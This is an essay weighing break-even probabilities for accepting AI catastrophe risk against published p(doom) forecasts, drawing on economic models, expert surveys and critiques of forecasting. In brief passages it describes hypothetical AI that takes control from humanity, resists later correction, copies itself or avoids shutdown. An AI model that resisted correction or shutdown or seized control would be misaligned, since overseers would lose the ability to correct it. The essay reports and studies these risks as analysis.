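# Whether accepting a few percent risk of AI catastrophe survives uncertainty about the risk

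## What accepting a few percent means and where the break-even point lies

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. Superintelligence, a related term, means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Supporters expect such systems to bring very fast economic growth and cures for the diseases that now kill most people. Critics and many supporters fear that such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended and end up killing everyone, or could permanently take control from humanity.

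Some people who take that danger seriously still want to go ahead. They put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent and think the benefits justify it. An *acceptance verdict*, as used here, is the judgement that a stated probability of catastrophe is worth bearing for the expected benefits.

Deciding whether to accept a risk of AI catastrophe means comparing two numbers. One is a *catastrophe estimate*, the probability that somebody gives for a defined AI-caused disaster by a defined date. The other is the *break-even probability*, the probability of catastrophe at which accepting the risk and declining it have equal expected value. Accepting has the higher expected value when the estimate is below the break-even probability. Most of the public argument is about the estimate, because published figures for human extinction or a similar disaster range from under 1% to above 50%. But a person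 who says that 3% is tolerable also assumes, even if they don't say so, that the break-even probability is at least 3%. The same 3% estimate would justify accepting the risk if the break-even probability were 5%, but not if it were 2%.

### Credence, chance and expected value

The word "probability" can mean either a chance or a credence. A chance is a fact about the world. A fair die lands on four about one time in six, whatever anybody thinks. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and it depends on what that person knows. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that a finished AI system either has a flaw that will certainly lead to disaster or has no such flaw. The chance of disaster is then either 0 or 100%, but an engineer who cannot tell which may reasonably have a credence of 5%, given her evidence.

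Catastrophe estimates are credences. They may partly reflect real chance, but much of what they express is ignorance. One model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) separates the two. In this model, the true probability of catastrophe is one of seven values between 1% and 99%. The decision-maker doesn't know which, and starts by treating all seven as equally likely. Her credence in catastrophe before any work or testing begins is therefore their average, 50%.

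*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. For a single yes-or-no choice with nothing further to learn, only the average credence affects the expected value. Someone who thinks a 1% risk and a 9% risk are equally likely gets the same answer as someone who is sure the risk is 5%. The difference between chance and ignorance matters when the decision-maker can run tests before choosing, or doubts that the evidence supports any particular average.

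### The break-even formula and a worked case

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if society accepts the risk. Let *G* be the gain if things go well and *L* the loss if they go badly, both measured against declining, so that declining is worth zero. Then

value of accepting = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Accepting and declining are equally good when this comes to zero, which happens when *G* = *p* × (*G* + *L*). So

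break-even probability = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *G* to *L*, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A break-even probability of 5% means that catastrophe is 19 times as bad as success is good. Converting the probability to a ratio is useful because tentative intuitions about "a few percent" rarely come in that form.

For example, if declining is worth 0, success is worth +1, and catastrophe (here, AI-caused human extinction by 2100) is worth −19, then accepting is worth (1 − *p*) − 19*p* = 1 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. Accepting breaks even when *p* is 5%.

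| Probability of catastrophe | Value of accepting |
|---|---|
| 1% | +0.8 |
| 3% | +0.4 |
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | −1 |
| 50% | −9 |

The payoffs are illustrative and don't establish 5% as the right threshold. They do show that the stakes are lopsided, since accepting is worth at most 1 even if the technology is completely safe, but −9 if the risk is 50%. Changing the payoffs can also reverse the verdict when the risk estimate stays the same. At a 3% risk, accepting is worth +0.4 if the loss is 19. If the loss is 49, the break-even probability falls to 2%, and accepting a 3% risk is worth about −0.5.

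Suppose that extinction would destroy all the value of the future we would have had by declining the risk. A loss-to-gain ratio of 19 to 1 then means that success would raise the value of that future from 19 units to 20, an improvement of about 5%. Anyone who expects AI to improve the future by more than that should use a higher break-even probability.

The break-even point can also be expressed in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. American output per person is about $85,000 a year. If a catastrophe means a loss of $10 million per person, a break-even probability of 5% implies that success is worth about $526,000 per person, or roughly six years of output. This estimate is rough because agencies use the $10 million figure for small risks to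 individuals, and it puts no value on future generations.

### When the payoff is years of life

Zero is a reference point and does not mean safety, as Bostrom stresses. About 170,000 people die every day under present conditions, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model offers two options: launch superintelligence now, or never. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is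 more than 40. The loss is 40 years and the gain is 1,360, so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% break-even probability depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, the loss is still 40 years and the break-even probability falls to 20/60, or about 33%. The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives figures for a life that is better as well as longer. If each year after a successful launch is worth two present years, the break-even probability rises from 33% to 66.7% in the 20-year case and from 97% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

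Discounting, by contrast, sharply lowers the break-even probability. Bostrom's later models include a "medium" discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, with life no better than today, that rate lowers the break-even probability from 97% to about 44%, because the later centuries of a very long life hardly count.

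The break-even point also depends on whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the possible gain and loss are equal if every year counts the same. He applies a mild correction from health economics, which alone lowers the break-even probability only to about 93% in the comparison of 40 years with 1,400. The coin flip suggests that many people are more reluctant to gamble their remaining years than this correction assumes.

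### When the payoff is consumption

Economists usually start from material living standards, and the answers then depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The standard measure of this is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it equals 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. At any value above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

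The economist Charles Jones built two models on this basis in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, later published in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. In the first, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs, and each year carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times annual consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). With an annual risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is above six, so continuing is still worthwhile.

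How much risk is worth accepting depends on the curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly as people get richer, so society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. With a curvature coefficient of 2, society stops the AI after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%, and with a coefficient of 3 it stops after 2.4 years, at 2%.

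If the annual risk doubles to 2%, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, which is below six, and the best choice is to switch the AI off immediately, whatever the curvature. Jones says that he made up both risk figures and could not rule out either. The best choice therefore changes from 40 years of AI to none well within his own uncertainty about the risk.

Jones's second model comes closer to a verdict on whether to accept the risk, because society takes the whole risk at once. When it adopts AI, everybody dies with some probability. The highest tolerable risk, or break-even probability, is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. This equals *G*/(*G* + *L*) because Jones counts death as zero. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and does nothing for health, the break-even probability is 35% with near-logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, and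 1.9% with a coefficient of 3.

The drop is due to the ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's value of life, an average American today is at 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Getting infinite consumption tomorrow would add one point, but ordinary growth would add part of that point anyway, so even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. The 5% in the worked case is very close to Jones's 4.9% by coincidence.

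Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of humanity. In their model, very fast growth requires handing the important decisions to AI. If the AI's goals fit human flourishing, growth rises from 1.75% to between 5% and 40% a year. If they do not, humanity goes extinct immediately. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner tolerates a 45% risk of extinction if the coefficient is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (A sentence in the paper prints the 0.28% figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a probability.) With a coefficient of 0.7, well-being has no ceiling and grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

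In some of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the planner does not develop the technology at all. One of these adds a second danger: the AI starts out with good goals but resists later correction, and humanity dies out after 50 years. They hold the chance of immediate extinction at 0.003% and ask how much of the delayed danger the planner would accept. With a coefficient of 2, the planner accepts none at any growth rate or discount rate they try, because the 0.003% risk alone is already too high. In another scenario, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption, and a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 or 2 declines the technology unless that link is practically zero.

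Two models with the same curvature give 4.9% and 0.001% because they differ on the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. Their assumed growth rates also differ, but that would push the results in the opposite direction. Jones sets the level so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, in line with the values that policymakers use. Growiec and Prettner set it at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a coefficient of 2, this makes a year of life worth some 47,000 years of consumption. With a coefficient of 1, it is worth about 11 years, fairly close to Jones's six, and the two models roughly agree.

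People routinely accept small risks of death for money, at rates nowhere near 47,000 to 1. Jones's calibration is therefore more believable here, and the smallest figures in Growiec and Prettner deserve little weight as thresholds. Their broader finding still holds, because Jones also finds that faster growth alone justifies only a small risk once well-being has a ceiling.

### Longer lives, and whose lives count

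Jones also lets AI improve health, which brings his results much closer to Bostrom's. Suppose that a successful AI cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even probability then rises from 4.9% to 29% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing to a person's well-being, but extra years of life do not have this limit. Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk of extinction, so a lower death rate offsets that risk directly.

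| Source | What success brings | How value falls off | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | It does not | 97% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | It does not | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth | Coefficient near 1 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth, death rate halved | Coefficient of 2 | 29% |
| Jones | Infinite consumption | Coefficient of 2 | 7.1% |
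| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | Coefficient of 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | Coefficient of 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | Coefficient of 2 | 0.001% |

All of these figures concern everyone dying at the moment of launch, adoption or takeover, yet they differ by a factor of nearly 100,000.

Bostrom's 97% also depends on counting only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts people who would live later. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 26,000 years at its present size, that each of those years of life counts fully, and that a successful launch does nothing for anyone not yet born. The loss from extinction in Bostrom's model then grows from 40 years per living person to nearly 26,000, and his 97% falls to 5%.

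The result depends heavily on the last of those suppositions, though. Jones tests what happens when a planner cares more about the distant future. With infinite consumption, a coefficient of 2 and no improvement in health, the break-even probability falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even probability rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations live longer as well. So concern for future people favours caution if success mainly makes people richer or mainly helps those now alive, but not necessarily otherwise.

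Critics have objected to the person-affecting view itself. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, since it probably leaves no one to carry on. Jones's model has the same feature. He observes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that this could justify lower thresholds than his.

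Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching at a risk below 97% raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits and harms fall on different people and the declining value of extra years, and his later models are meant to include such factors. The paper also disclaims support for any particular policy. The reply is logically right, and anyone who quotes 97% as a tolerable risk has misused the figure. But readers are not entirely to blame for the misreading, because the table that holds the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk" and the abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as often worth accepting.

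In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation concerns people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that hardly any ordinary people would accept a 20% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. A strong dislike of the gamble can be included in the formula by making *L* larger. But no change of payoffs can account for the need for consent, because a risk well below the break-even probability could still be one that nobody had the right to impose.

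### Fixing the break-even point before looking at estimates

Someone who already wants a particular verdict can find a respectable model that supports it. Suppose a person estimates a 10% risk of AI-caused human extinction by 2100. Under Jones's model with a coefficient of 2 and no gain in health, she should decline the risk. If she assumes near-logarithmic utility, or that AI halves the death rate, she should accept it. None of these choices is absurd, and each is supported by a published paper. But if she chooses after seeing the 10%, comparing it with the break-even point no longer tests whether the risk is acceptable. Medical researchers face the same temptation, so they register what will count as success before a trial begins.

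The remedy is to write down the payoffs first: whose lives count, how fast extra consumption and extra years lose value, how heavily to discount the future, whether success lengthens life, and what would happen if the person declined. These answers give a break-even probability, or a range if she is unsure. She can still change it later if she learns more about the payoffs. For instance, a new medical result might be a good reason to expect longer lives. An uncomfortable catastrophe estimate is not a reason to change it, because it isn't evidence of how good success or how bad extinction would be. In the worked case, the break-even probability is 5% whether the catastrophe estimates turn out to be 1% or 50%.

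## Collecting the estimates and making them comparable

In the worked case, the break-even probability of 5% is for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. A catastrophe estimate is usefully comparable with that number only if it describes the same disaster, and most published estimates do not. They differ in the event, the date, the conditions the forecaster assumes, and who supplied the number.

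Estimates often refer to one of three events: human extinction, the death of at least 10% of humanity within a few years, or disempowerment, in which people may survive but permanently lose control of their future. Extinction would normally involve the death of more than 10% of humanity, so a consistent forecaster gives it a lower probability than mass death. Disempowerment overlaps with both, and a forecaster could rate it as more or less likely than mass death without contradiction.

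"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Other experts put the risk of catastrophe by the same year below 1%, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because they define catastrophe differently. A catastrophic outcome in the survey could mean $100 billion in losses, which is what a single severe hurricane can cost, or a million deaths, whereas 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people.

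### The 2026 forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitical questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Of the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). More than half were economists or think-tank staff, so many of LEAP's experts do not build AI systems.

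The most relevant survey is Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, also gives these probabilities under two scenarios. If progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimates under rapid progress are about 12 times as high for 2030 and 5 times as high for 2050 and 2100.

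In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The estimates depend heavily on the size of the event. The median expert estimate is 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but 2% for one that kills more than 10% of humanity.

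In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median answer from four of the highest-scoring models on an index of general capability. Every week, each model searches the web and reads sources before answering. On September 10 the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures, and the experts' overall medians from Wave 9, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

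The models' median for 2050 is three times the human experts', but it's hard to know how much new information that adds. All four models came from either Anthropic or OpenAI and can find earlier human forecasts on the web, so they probably share mistakes with each other and with people. The institute's main reason for taking them seriously is that a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill, but such a test can only score questions that already have answers.

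Dividing each rise in risk by the number of years it covers makes the periods easier to compare. The LEAP experts' medians imply a risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout the century, with no especially dangerous period. The AI models' medians imply about 0.1% a year until 2030, nearly 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2050, and about half that afterwards. These rates are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and the two medians may come from different forecasters.

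### What prominent individuals have estimated

The probabilities of doom, or "p(doom)", that reach the news usually come from individuals, few of whom specify both an event and a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did both in a September 2026 post, writing that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). His estimate comes to at least 1% a year, and 1% is the rate that Jones made up for his first model.

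Matching the definitions makes the gap between Hubinger and the LEAP experts look wider. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at more than 10%. The median LEAP expert gives a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies over a period more than twice as long.

The estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can't be matched to the others because he named no date or event. Asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the phrase to include threats to the systems society depends on and serious misuse of AI. In announcing AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute turned it into a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and contrasted it with the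 LEAP experts' 2%. That comparison is unsound, which is surprising given how carefully the institute defines its own questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to certain of disaster. He once told a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. The only time limit this implies is the reporter's natural lifespan. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, while *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists it as 99.99%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times smaller at 99.99% than at 99%.

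At the other extreme, Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

Estimates also depend on which community is asked. In February 2026, a group of 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect disaster are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, so that median is not good evidence of what AI experts in general think.

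### How much of the spread survives

Two older exercises are useful because their organisers specified in advance the event to be forecast and the date by which it would have to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuading one another. A smaller follow-up in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The table shows the results of both exercises alongside the newer figures.

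| Respondents | Event | Condition | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | None | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | Slow progress to 2030 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | Rapid progress to 2030 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Four AI models (AIRO), 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | None | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
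| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | None | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | None | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction (under 5,000 people left) | None | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | None | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI-caused extinction or unrecoverable collapse | None | 2100 | 0.12% |
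| Concerned group, 2023 | Same | None | 2100 | 20% |
| AI safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | None | About 2036 | Above 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Not stated | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | AI kills a particular reporter | None | Reporter's lifetime | 99.5% |

Much of the spread between groups' estimates disappears when they use the same definition of catastrophe. Four groups estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their medians range from 2.13% to 12.3%, a factor of about six. For 2050, the factor is about eight. Headlines that set 0.38% beside 25% are comparing superforecasters' estimate of extinction with a chief executive's estimate of a vaguely defined bad outcome.

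The 2022 AI experts' estimate of 12% and the 2026 LEAP experts' estimate of 5% concern nearly the same event by the same date. But LEAP surveyed a different population, which includes economists and think-tank researchers, so the lower estimate doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried.

Matching the definitions does much less to reconcile individuals' estimates. Everybody in the 2022 tournament answered the same question about AI-caused extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001% and the 95th percentile was 37%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A group's median hides this variation, which matters when pooling the estimates.

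Some of the variation comes from the form of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the surveyors asked. The public's answers vary far more with wording, so they are unlikely to reflect settled beliefs. In one comparison, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another. The questions differed in the example probabilities they offered or in their use of odds instead of percentages.

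### Why the disagreement lasted

In the 2023 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people continued to disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

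The participants had eight weeks to read, argue and forecast. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents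 by only about 1.2 points.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive by 2100, giving median probabilities of 90% and 88% to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

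Much of the gap closed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world around 2450, and the concerned group around 2045. Most of the harm the sceptics feared would come after 2100, so their 0.12% leaves it out, and so does an acceptance verdict that counts only harm up to 2100.

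Changing the event less drastically had a smaller effect. When the researchers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%. The ratio falls from about 170 to 32, which is still a large disagreement. The study's main definition was unusually strict, since collapse had to leave the world with under a million people, or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for a million years. It wouldn't count a takeover in which AI kept people alive and the economy grew, although many people who worry about AI have that in mind.

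The researchers found that a disagreement about how the world works lay beneath these differences. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on new continents. No experiment before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

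Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement among AI professionals at large. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think the risks were overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

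The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the term. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

The correlation has at least two explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn the arguments. The sample can't distinguish between these, and most of its safety researchers came from the AI safety fellowship Field was affiliated with. The 22 participants in the 2023 study knew the arguments well and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100, so teaching everyone the vocabulary would probably not produce agreement.

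### Whether the numbers carry evidence

If dozens of hours of argument barely change the estimates, the estimates may reflect very little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on such forecasts, because a government owes the public a justification that reasonable people could accept. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they allow that companies may find it helpful.

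A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, looks at drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

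A good theory makes it possible to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. No comparable theory exists for the technology and politics on which the development of AI depends.

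The remaining basis for an estimate is trust in the forecaster's record, but a habit of exaggerating very small risks is practically impossible to detect from that record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it accurately, while the second never gives a figure below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take roughly 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

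The thought experiment is correct, but deciding whether to accept the risk doesn't require such fine distinctions. In the worked case, it would be enough to know whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%. If somebody assigned 5% to each of 60 independent events and none of them happened, people could reasonably start to doubt the forecasts, because that result would have had less than a 5% chance if they were right. But nobody has 60 events that resemble the arrival of superintelligence, so the complaint about track records is largely the complaint about reference classes again.

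Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to err upwards, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other biases could lower the estimates, but set those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

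Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. They call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent", and listeners interpret such words very differently. A number at least lets others see what the speaker believes and how that belief changes. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, two weeks before it began. Some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

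Hickman is right that "negligible" is an implicit claim about probability. The Ukraine example is less persuasive, because wars are common enough to learn from, troop movements supplied new evidence every week, and the question had an answer within months. An extinction forecast for 2100 has none of these advantages. Her reply makes a good case for stating beliefs as numbers but gives little reason to trust any particular number about extinction.

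A reader of the essay raised a more damaging objection, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. But if nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it's hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

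Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions gives a government a reason not to ban something on the basis of a guess. But it doesn't help someone who says a few percent is a tolerable risk, because they are also relying on a guess, and are using it to justify exposing everyone else to the danger. Anyone who fully accepts the critique has to give up both the claim that the risk is below 5% and the claim that it is above 5%.

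### What forecasters' records show

Some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, as can several later predictions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

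Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of later progress and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

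The superforecasters' errors about test scores are only indirect evidence that their low estimates of catastrophe are wrong too, or that the more worried experts have earned more trust. The probability of an AI catastrophe is the probability that powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Forecasts of test scores bear mainly on whether powerful AI arrives. In the 2023 study, both sides already put the probability of its arrival by 2100 at around 90%, so a sceptic who became certain of it would raise her estimate of catastrophe by only about a ninth if nothing else changed.

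Todd's results give another reason to doubt the inference. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on total output and employment by now. They misjudged AI's capabilities but not how quickly the economy would change as a result. A catastrophe, like economic change, would be an effect on the world, and forecasts of mathematics scores don't test beliefs about whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether people will manage to stop it. Most of the misses also stem from the same surprise, that AI in general advanced faster than expected, so there are fewer separate errors than there appear to be.

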